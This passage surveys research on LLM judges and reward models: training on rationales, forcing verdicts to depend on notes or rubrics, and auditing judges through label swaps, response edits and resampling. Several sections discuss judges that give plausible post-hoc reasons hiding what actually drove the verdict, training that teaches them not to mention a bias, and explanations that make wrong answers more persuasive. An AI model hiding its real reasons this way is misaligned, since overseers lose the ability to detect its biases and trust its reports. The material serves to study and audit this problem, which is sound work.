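In a small test with 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time by itself and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. But human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets have none. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* therefore describes a learned critique grader, MetaRM, that can grade critiques of pairs no human has commented on. It takes the question, both responses and the judge's critique, and is trained to predict the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have given. The researchers keep updating MetaRM while the judge trains, because the judge's critiques become less like the ones MetaRM was first trained on.

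They report that this worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data. Two DeepSeek-distilled judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did better on HelpSteer3 when the reward included human critiques than when it was based only on outcomes. The advantage appeared after about 70 training steps and lasted. In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues instead turn human critiques into general criteria for judging pairs without critiques, and they report gains on seven benchmarks.

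### Ranking reasons without a reference

DECERT, the method of Sun and colleagues, doesn't need reference reasons. It scores each rationale on soundness, coverage and decision support, then takes the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a rationale that fails badly on one can't make up for it with high scores on the others.

Sun and colleagues built the training data from about 12,000 HelpSteer3 response pairs, sampling three judgments of each pair from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. When some verdicts were right and others wrong, they matched the best judgment with the worst, always ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. When all eight verdicts were right, they matched the best rationale with the worst if their scores differed by more than 0.25. They then trained the judge with direct preference optimization, which makes the better judgment in each match more probable relative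 to the worse one.

The two rationales about the travel time of light both chose the right response, but the one that found the mistake scored 0.98 overall and the other scored 0.49. The scores can therefore rank rationales even when all of them reach the correct verdict, as they did for about 3,000 of DECERT's 8,000 training pairs.

### How much the rationales improve

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, training with the combined reward raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 25% to 37%, while outcome-only training lowered it to 21%. On creative writing, which the training data didn't cover in this form, the combined reward raised consistency by only 1.4 points, to 25%, but outcome-only training left it at 17%. Outcome-only training also made one-sided praise common, but such praise almost disappeared with the combined reward.

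DECERT training also made rationales agree more with human reasons, although it used no human reasons. Their average precision rose from 0.206 to 0.262, but only to 0.221 when training left out the all-correct pairs. This evidence is useful because the test differs from the scores that DECERT trains on.

The next table gives the results for *R-Align*. Its baseline is outcome-only training with the same settings, and all figures are percentages.

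| Judge | Test | Spurious correctness before training | After outcome-only | After R-Align | Accuracy after outcome-only | Accuracy after R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | PPE-Preference | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
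| Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 21.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | PPE-Preference | 45.2 | 47.4 | 34.9 | 63.7 | 63.6 |

Outcome-only training hardly changed the 8B judge's spurious correctness and didn't worsen it on HelpSteer3. R-Align lowered it for both judges on every test. However, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references for both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from the judges learning the kinds of reasons Gemini gives.

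The policies improved too. Policies trained with R-Align judges averaged 59.7 with the 8B judge and 61.7 with the 14B judge, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 with outcome-only judges of the same sizes. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the policy trained with the combined reward scored 69.1 on the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of demanding user requests, compared with 62.0 for outcome-only training.

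### Better reasons or better-looking reasons?

All these rewards depend on the written reasons and the verdict, and a judge can produce both without using the reasons to reach the verdict. Suppose the layout-biased notebook judge sees that B has the neat layout, writes that A multiplies wrongly, and chooses B. It receives full reward under every rule above. It will lose reward on pairs where the worse response has the neater layout, but outcome-only training already penalises those errors.

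The rewards can discourage disclosure. Under two of the rules, a judge earns 0 if it chooses B because of B's list and states that reason. It can earn 1 by citing the multiplication instead, without changing how it chooses. So when rationales mention style less often after training, the judge may rely on style less, or it may have learned not to mention it.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* makes the general objection that a reward based only on generated text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from post-hoc rationalization. It describes one attempt to solve this by also giving the reward model information about what influenced the output inside the model that produced it. Sun and colleagues concede that their results do not establish that DECERT's rationales reflect the judge's "latent decision process".

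An experiment in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* supports the objection. When the researchers rewarded only the rationale, the judge began to give verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. Learning to write the reasons people give evidently didn't make the judge base its verdicts on them. Multiplying the rationale reward by verdict correctness removes the incentive for such contradictions, but it only requires the reasons and the verdict to both be right, not that the verdict depend on the reasons.

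One could reply that the verdicts also improved, which wouldn't happen if training had changed only the wording. The table compares judges trained on the same data with and without a reward for rationales. RM-Bench tests whether judges notice subtle errors and resist misleading style. DECERT's JudgeBench figures count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders of the responses.

| Method | Judge | RM-Bench, outcome only | RM-Bench, with rationales | JudgeBench, outcome only | JudgeBench, with rationales |
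|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision × verdict | Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Average precision × verdict | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| DECERT | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 | 67.0 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| DECERT | Qwen3-8B | 73.5 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

These gains are good evidence that the training changed how the judges decide. The RM-Bench results also suggest that style misleads them a little less. But the judges could have improved without coming to depend on their critiques. A critique such as "A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong" contains more information about what to look for than the label "B". A model trained on such critiques may read responses more carefully, which would improve its critiques and its verdicts separately.

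The simplest reading of the R-Align results is that the training changed the judge's reasons much more than its verdicts. On PPE-Preference, the 14B judge's spurious correctness was almost 19 points lower after R-Align training than after outcome-only training, and its accuracy was the same. On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was almost 18 points lower and accuracy was 0.8 points higher. Accuracy may hide some changes in the verdicts, because changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong cancel out.

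It is unclear whether DECERT reduces position bias by improving the judge's reasons. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-8B gave the same verdict after the responses swapped places 67.9% of the time before training and 81.4% after it, but comparing it with the untrained judge doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales. A better comparison is with outcome-only training of Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the all-correct pairs raised the share of RM-Bench pairs that the judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. However, when Sun and colleagues averaged the three rationale scores instead of multiplying them, the share was 43.0%, lower than with no reward for rationales. If better reasons made the judge more stable, such a small change in the scoring shouldn't have reversed the benefit.

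A judge that responds less to the order of the answers has one fewer influence to leave out of its critiques. This improves disclosure, but only about order. To find out whether training made verdicts depend more on the critiques, researchers would have to take two judges, one trained with a reward for rationales and one without, delete or swap their critiques, and compare how many verdicts change.

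### Proof-Before-Preference

Tapwal and colleagues tried to build in the dependence with a procedure for comparing summaries, which they call Proof-Before-Preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Each note must quote or point to the passage that supports it, and the judge may not give a verdict yet.
2. The procedure locks the notes, so that the judge can't edit them.
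3. Using only the notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
4. The judge adds up the scores, with equal weights unless told otherwise, and prefers the summary with the higher total or declares a tie. Its justification must refer to the notes.

They compared this with their basic prompt and with one that told the judge to consider the same four criteria but required no notes. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B judged 1,000 pairs of near-equivalent summaries, first without source labels and then with them.

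| Prompt | Labels | Prefers Summary 1 | Tie | Prefers Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 540 | 0 | 460 |
| Basic | Yes | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Criteria without notes | No | 97 | 840 | 63 |
| Criteria without notes | Yes | 680 | 215 | 105 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | No | 34 | 937 | 29 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | Yes | 39 | 925 | 36 |

With Proof-Before-Preference, the labels had almost no effect, and the other four judges showed the same pattern. When the researchers corrected swapped labels, judges using this method revised only 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% under the basic prompt. A prompt that named the criteria did not stop the labels from influencing the judge.

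Nothing enforces the instruction to score "using only the locked notes". The published prompt contains the instructions for both notes and scores, together with the source document, both summaries and their labels. The judge can still read the summaries and labels while it scores, so they could influence the scores directly.

The experiment also cannot show that the notes caused the improvement. The procedure produced ties in 82% to 94% of cases. Ties were usually the right answer for these near-equivalent summaries, but a judge that nearly always declares a tie will look stable whatever labels it sees. Adding up whole-number scores may also produce many ties even without the notes. A harder test would use summaries that differ in quality and attach the flattering label to the worse one. Frequent ties would also be a drawback when training a policy, since a tie doesn't indicate which response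 to reinforce.

Fully tying the verdict to the notes would require a fresh call to the model that includes the notes but not the responses or labels. The responses could then affect the verdict only through the notes, which would satisfy even the strict definition of faithfulness in *CASE*. Anyone could change the notes and see exactly how the verdict changed.

This would guarantee that the verdict depends on the notes, but not that the notes disclose what shaped them. The layout-biased notebook judge would still write notes that favour the neater response, and the second call would follow them, so layout would decide the result without appearing in the notes. The second call also couldn't catch errors in the notes, such as a false claim that A forgot the discount, because it can't see A.

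### Calculating the score from separate verdicts

Another way to enforce the dependence is to have a program calculate the score. The judge answers yes or no to each item of a rubric, and the program combines the answers according to their weights. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Portuguese-language chats, contrasts this with holistic scoring, in which the judge reads the rubric as guidance but chooses one overall score itself. A holistic judge can mark every item as met and still give 4 out of 10, which can't happen when a formula sets the score.

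In the notebook example, response A earned 1/4 because it showed its working but had the wrong total. Those two judgments account for the whole score, and marking the total as correct would have raised it to 1. A reader can establish this part of the explanation without an experiment.

But each yes or no is itself a verdict. If the judge marks the total in the neater response as correct regardless of its value, layout still affects the judgment, and the formula carries that error into the score. *ExecRubrics* (2026) similarly notes that people can inspect the criteria, but what each one means in practice depends on the judge model. If the judge also explains each answer, the earlier questions about critiques apply to those explanations too.

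The formula for combining criterion verdicts seems to matter less than the verdicts themselves. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared several ways of weighting and grouping the same verdicts, and none gave a consistent improvement. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out a remaining weakness of equal weights, which count a verdict the judge was unsure about as much as one it was confident in.

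### When criterion verdicts echo an overall impression

A judge may form a general preference and then answer each criterion to fit it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, studied this in judges that write their own criteria, compare the responses on each one, and then give an overall preference. Outcome-only training made such a judge's overall preferences on HelpSteer3 more accurate (from 72.8% to 74.9%) but its criterion verdicts less accurate (from 58.6% to 54.3%).

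The proposed remedy, STEP-GRM, uses a second model that judges one criterion at a time without seeing the other criteria or the judge's overall preference. During training, the judge earns extra reward when its criterion verdicts match the second model's, and it also learns from reference rubrics. With both additions, criterion accuracy rose to 65.8% and overall accuracy to 76.7%. Without the reward for criterion verdicts, criterion accuracy was 56.5%.

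The second model may be less independent than it looks. It learned from the evaluations of a larger model that had judged all the criteria and the overall preference together, and the researchers kept only the evaluations where the overall preference was right. The overall preference could therefore have influenced some of the criterion verdicts in its training labels. STEP-GRM's judge also still writes the overall preference itself, so that preference can conflict with the criterion verdicts. And because the judge writes its criteria after reading both responses, it could choose criteria that suit the response it already prefers. A rubric fixed before anyone sees the responses would prevent that.

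Asking about each criterion in a separate call keeps one answer from influencing the next, although the judge still sees the whole response each time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used separate calls for this reason in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice, three recent language models agreed with human labels 70% to 80% of the time. If each answer is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, all five answers on a five-item rubric will be right in about a third of cases.

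A second judge may not catch these errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. The pattern was similar when the language models read the whole rubric at once. Jev was also about as accurate as the language models on many of the tests, so a criterion verdict can be right without a written explanation.

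A judge's written verdict can also leave out information present in its activations. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the yes-or-no answers that Qwen3-1.7B wrote agreed with GPT-4o's on 52% of criteria, while a probe of its activations agreed on 75%. A formula that adds up the written answers can't recover the information missing from them.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a judge that writes and runs a program for mechanical criteria that don't need a language model's opinion, such as a word limit. The judge may cite only output that the program returned, but it still writes the verdict after it sees that output. The judges that Brown and colleagues tested often gathered the right evidence with their tools and then deferred to a false note about what an expert had decided. Letting the program's output set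 the criterion's verdict would prevent this for a word limit or a sum, but not for empathy or tone, which no program can check.

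## Can people audit reward decisions by reading the critiques?

An auditor of a reward model wants to catch wrong verdicts, find the bias behind them, and predict how the model will judge new responses. Catching a wrong verdict requires knowing only which response is better. Finding a bias requires knowing what caused the verdicts, and so does predicting verdicts on responses that differ from those already judged.

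### Reading critiques without the responses

*PRIMEAPE*, published in November 2026, includes a test of whether people can infer a judge's verdict from its rationale alone. The researchers took 390 rationales from twelve judges, 130 each in English, Norwegian and Urdu. About half accompanied verdicts that disagreed with the human label. For each language, two of the researchers read the rationales without seeing the user's instruction or the responses, and chose A, B, tie or "can't tell" as the verdict. As a control, they also read 75 rationales written by people, and correctly identified the writer's preference in 99% of them.

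When the judge was wrong, readers inferred its wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%, and for most of the rest they answered "can't tell". When the judge was right, they inferred its verdict from 85%. Rationales for wrong verdicts were therefore about as clear as those for right ones, so an auditor can't find the errors by looking for muddled arguments. Readers noticed reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in only 1.8% of the judges' rationales.

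Readers were asked which response the judge had chosen, not whether it had chosen well, so the 87% isn't the rate at which critiques fool people. Many rationales name the winner outright, and a text that argues for one response can hardly imply the other. The figure for the correct verdict was therefore bound to be low.

Readers who could see the responses would probably catch some of these errors. The researchers used a model to estimate how much of the human annotators' reasoning each rationale covered, but they did not check these estimates against people's judgments. Rationales averaged 36 to 39 out of 100 when the verdict was right and 21 to 23 when it was wrong. An auditor might notice that a critique leaves out the important points, but would first have to compare the responses and work out what those points are.

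### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

OpenAI's study of its critic model is the closest test of people who had both the work and a critique. It found that critiques made no significant difference to accuracy on harder code. Most other evidence concerns people deciding whether to accept an AI's answer to a question. These experiments did not test judges, but they show how explanations can affect readers.

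The most encouraging result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave each of 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Four groups of 20 saw different kinds of support. In the table, which gives all figures as percentages, "recovered" means that a person rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

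| What people saw | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Answer and the AI's probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

The AI explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Only the group that read them was more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%. Even so, this group corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers (38 of 80, up from 22). That increase is less certain than the gain in accuracy. The paper gives the same test statistic for both, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

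The same paper reports a different result for visual puzzles in which people inferred a missing panel. In one experiment, 27 people answered, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise after each. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In a separate comparison of 100 people, those who read AI explanations recovered from 16.2% of wrong answers. This was the lowest rate of any group with AI support, but the differences between these groups were not statistically significant.

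One plausible reason for the contrast is that readers can check a verbal argument against the words of an LSAT question, but can't easily check a verbal account of a visual pattern. If so, critiques should help auditors most when the claims are easy to check. It is much easier to recompute 12 × 3.40 than to check a claim that one story sounds more natural than another.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied readers who mostly couldn't check the answers themselves. High school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them right, and each condition had 25 people.

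| What people saw | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| The model's full chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| A summary of that chain | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8, while chains of thought left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest with no explanation (47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other conditions). Each condition had about 100 wrong answers, so even the 7-point advantage of arguments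 for and against could be due to chance.

People rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments after a different model, DeepSeek R1, had produced the answers and the chains of thought. An auditor's sense of having understood a verdict is therefore poor evidence of what caused it.

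Showing both sides doesn't always help either. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. Each answer came with arguments written by GPT-4o for it, against it, or both. An argument in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by almost half a point, while an argument against lowered the average for right answers by more than a point.

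People who saw both arguments distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than an earlier group who saw none. The gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers fell from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on questions about social situations, and from about 1.9 to 1.5 on general knowledge. These people already had good intuitions, which the arguments could weaken, whereas the exam participants had little basis for judging answers without help. An auditor may be in either position, depending on what the judge is evaluating.

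### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of how well explanations help people find errors. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of "error verifiability", v_bal, that avoids this problem. A reader first judges whether each answer is right without seeing the explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the reader judged it correctly. v_bal is readers' average accuracy across the four groups once they have the explanation, with each group weighted equally.

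The table works through two invented readers.

| Answer | Judgment without the explanation | Accuracy of a reader who accepts everything | Accuracy of a reader who uses the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Right | Rejected | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| v_bal | | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Reading the explanation can correct the first judgment in the second and fourth groups, where it was mistaken. In the other two groups the first judgment was already correct, so reading the explanation can only leave it unchanged or make it wrong.

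Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on 40 competition maths answers. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each student judged only eight answers in each condition, so the difference is about four judgments and may be due to chance. Three language models, answering immediately, improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the explanations. Explanations seem to help readers who couldn't work out the answer themselves, and the students mostly could.

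The larger experiments, on maths and factual questions, used language models as readers. Training made models much more accurate without making their errors easier to detect. In one case, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted without the explanation but caught with it fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after training on preferences. More accurate models also tended to score lower on v_bal. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers sound more convincing, but the errors that remain as a model improves are probably on harder questions, which would make them harder to catch however the model wrote.

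New information helped, such as an external fact check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at a maths problem. Rewording explanations or adding expressions of confidence didn't help consistently.

Researchers could apply the same measure to reward models by showing people pairs of responses with the judge's verdict, then adding the critique and seeing which of their judgments change. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published v_bal for a judge's critiques.

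Asking another model to read the critiques would be cheaper, but models are also easy to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. Adding a plausible explanation led them to accept 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had otherwise called "definitely incorrect". Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points on average, so anyone tracking accuracy alone would miss the problem.

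A second judge may also share the first one's mistakes. Among the five best judges in *PRIMEAPE*, a judge was wrong on 69% of the comparisons that another got wrong, compared with 38% of all comparisons.

### Can readers tell which reasons mattered?

To find a bias by reading, an auditor would have to identify which parts of the text affected the verdict. People did badly at a similar task in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025). The researchers deleted single sentences from a model's chains of thought about simple maths problems and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences would change the later one if it were missing. People chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the popular choice was right only about 40%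 of the time.

This test may underestimate how well people can audit verdicts. In one published question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence it depended on was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Removing that filler made the model begin the next step differently, but may not have changed its final answer. An auditor can ignore such dependencies and concentrate on what changes the verdict.

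Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured effects on the final answer itself. They had small Qwen3 models solve maths problems, then made each model finish its response 50 times from each point in the chain of thought. For each step:

- importance = share of runs that reach the original answer after the step − share that reach it before the step

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking sentences questioning whether it had made an error. One had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer, while the other, which uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

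Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps from their smallest model met this standard on the main test set. They asked language models, not people, to find those steps by reading, and scored the models by average precision. Random guessing scores about 0.02, and even a perfect reader could expect only about 0.5 to 0.64, because 50 runs give only an estimate of each step's importance.

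The best untrained reader scored a ninth of that ceiling. Readers trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 when the response ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 when it ended in a right one. Wrong answers often appeared abruptly in the last step, which may have given readers an easy clue. A critique of a few sentences is much simpler than these chains, so an auditor might do better with one. But the results give little reason to think a reader can tell which sentence in a sound critique produced the verdict.

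Resampling can also show that none of the sentences swayed the verdict. In another experiment, a Qwen3 model judged whether people had behaved badly in everyday situations. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint favouring one answer, only 15% did, because the model was usually near-certain to give its answer before it began reasoning. The layout-biased notebook judge might show the same pattern, with a high chance of choosing B at every point in its critique. An auditor could then conclude that the verdict was settled early, but not that layout had settled it.

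### Auditing without trusting the text

Other audits treat the critique as unreliable or don't use one at all. The simplest is to swap labels, which has shown that some judges' verdicts follow labels that never appear in their stated reasons. But these results apply only to the labels and tasks tested. Tapwal and colleagues note that they studied only summaries and did not report confidence intervals or variation across repeated runs.

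To look for biases in how a judge reads the responses themselves, an auditor has to edit them. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, did this for scalar reward models, which write no critiques. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model picks out the words in both responses that relate to one attribute, such as clarity, correctness or harmlessness.
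2. It rewrites the preferred response to be worse on that attribute, or the rejected one to be better, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the new version.
4. The auditor records whether the preference reversed, and repeats the process for 15 attributes.

Scores or choices alone aren't enough to audit reward decisions, as one comparison shows. Two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred a response that declined to identify the owner of a phone number. One model's preference reversed after several kinds of edits, including ones that made the response less appropriate, less relevant or less assertive. The other model's preference was more robust and depended mainly on how the response handled sensitive information. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for the same choice. If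 both models had written "this response protects the owner's privacy", a reader could not have told from that sentence that their preferences depended on different things.

The edits also exposed unexpected preferences. On a question about betting on dog fights, the second model gave a refusal a higher score after an edit made it disrespectful to the user. The method can only detect the influence of attributes on its list, though, and an edit may change more than intended. In about a fifth of the comparisons, none of the 15 edits to the preferred response reversed the choice.

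In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test a language model's reasons for a reward model's preferences by editing the responses. For example, if the stated reason is that the reward model gives higher scores to ordered steps, they add ordered steps to the lower-scoring response and remove them from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the first response's score rises and the second's falls. GPT-4o's reasons for the preferences of three scalar reward models passed only 35% to 38% of the time. Reasons from explainers that He and colleagues trained on the results of such edits passed 38% to 48% of the time.

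Some reasons may have failed because the edits were poor, but most failed even when the explainer had learned from the reward model's reactions. Researchers could apply the same test to a generative reward model's critiques, which would be stricter than asking whether a critique sounds right.

The tested reasons were useful for finding biases. From 50 pairs of responses, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including padding and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. Training against these preferences raised the model's score on a test of resistance to reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of general preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement came from additional training rather than from targeting the biases.

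The table compares what different audits can establish.

| Audit | What the auditor does | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Compares the critique with the responses | False claims and overlooked errors | What caused the verdict |
| Label swap | Exchanges labels and reruns the judge | That a label affects verdicts | Other cues, and the effect of having labels at all |
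| Response edits | Changes one feature and reruns the judge | That the feature affects the score | Features nobody edits, and side effects of the edit |
| Resampling | Restarts the judge after each sentence | Which sentences made the verdict more likely | What settled a verdict before the first sentence |
| Critique swap | Replaces the critique and asks for a verdict | That verdicts depend on the written reasons | What shaped the original critique |

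These tests also differ in how much computation they need. Swapping the labels takes one extra run per pair, plus any repeats to measure noise. Editing both responses on 15 attributes takes 30 rewrites. Resampling a five-sentence critique 50 times from the start and 50 times after each sentence takes 300 runs.

### Predicting new verdicts

A critique explains one verdict, so an auditor has to guess the general rule behind it. Suppose the auditor reads that A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong and infers that the notebook judge chooses answers with correct totals. The table shows how well that rule predicts the judge's verdicts if the judge actually chooses by layout.

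| Response with the right total | Response with the neat layout | Auditor's prediction | Layout-biased judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B | B |
| B | A | B | A |
| A | B | A | B |
| A | A | A | A |

If responses with the right total are usually also neatly laid out, the auditor's predictions will be accurate for a long time. They will fail when a policy learns to write neat responses with wrong totals, which is when auditors most need accurate predictions. A fair test of critiques would therefore have people predict the judge's choices on edited pairs like those in the middle rows.

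Auditors could instead read a set of rules that summarises many verdicts. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) produced such rules for a judge that detects harmful content and checked them against the judge's individual decisions. People found the summaries more useful than those from a baseline method, but understood the judge's policy only marginally better. They struggled to understand the most faithful explanations, so an accurate description of a judge may be too complicated for an auditor to use.

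Asking a reader to predict what would happen may work better than asking whether the reasons are good. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, AI judges' ratings of whether an explanation was correct barely predicted whether its advice would overturn a denied request. When the researchers asked one of those judges, Luna, whether the advice would work, its ratings separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97. They could rely on Luna only because they could check the outcomes exactly. For a reward model, that check would be to edit the response and run the model again.

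### What to check by reading and what to test

An auditor without access to the judge can still check a specific claim, such as "A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong", against the response. A false claim is a reason to review the verdict.

If the claim is true, the auditor still needs an experiment to find out whether it caused the verdict. The auditor can correct A's product and total without changing its layout, then swap the two layouts without changing the sums. Each version needs several runs, in both orders, so that the auditor doesn't mistake random variation or position bias for an effect. If the verdict follows the layout rather than the total, the auditor has found a bias that is missing from the critique, even though the critique is true.
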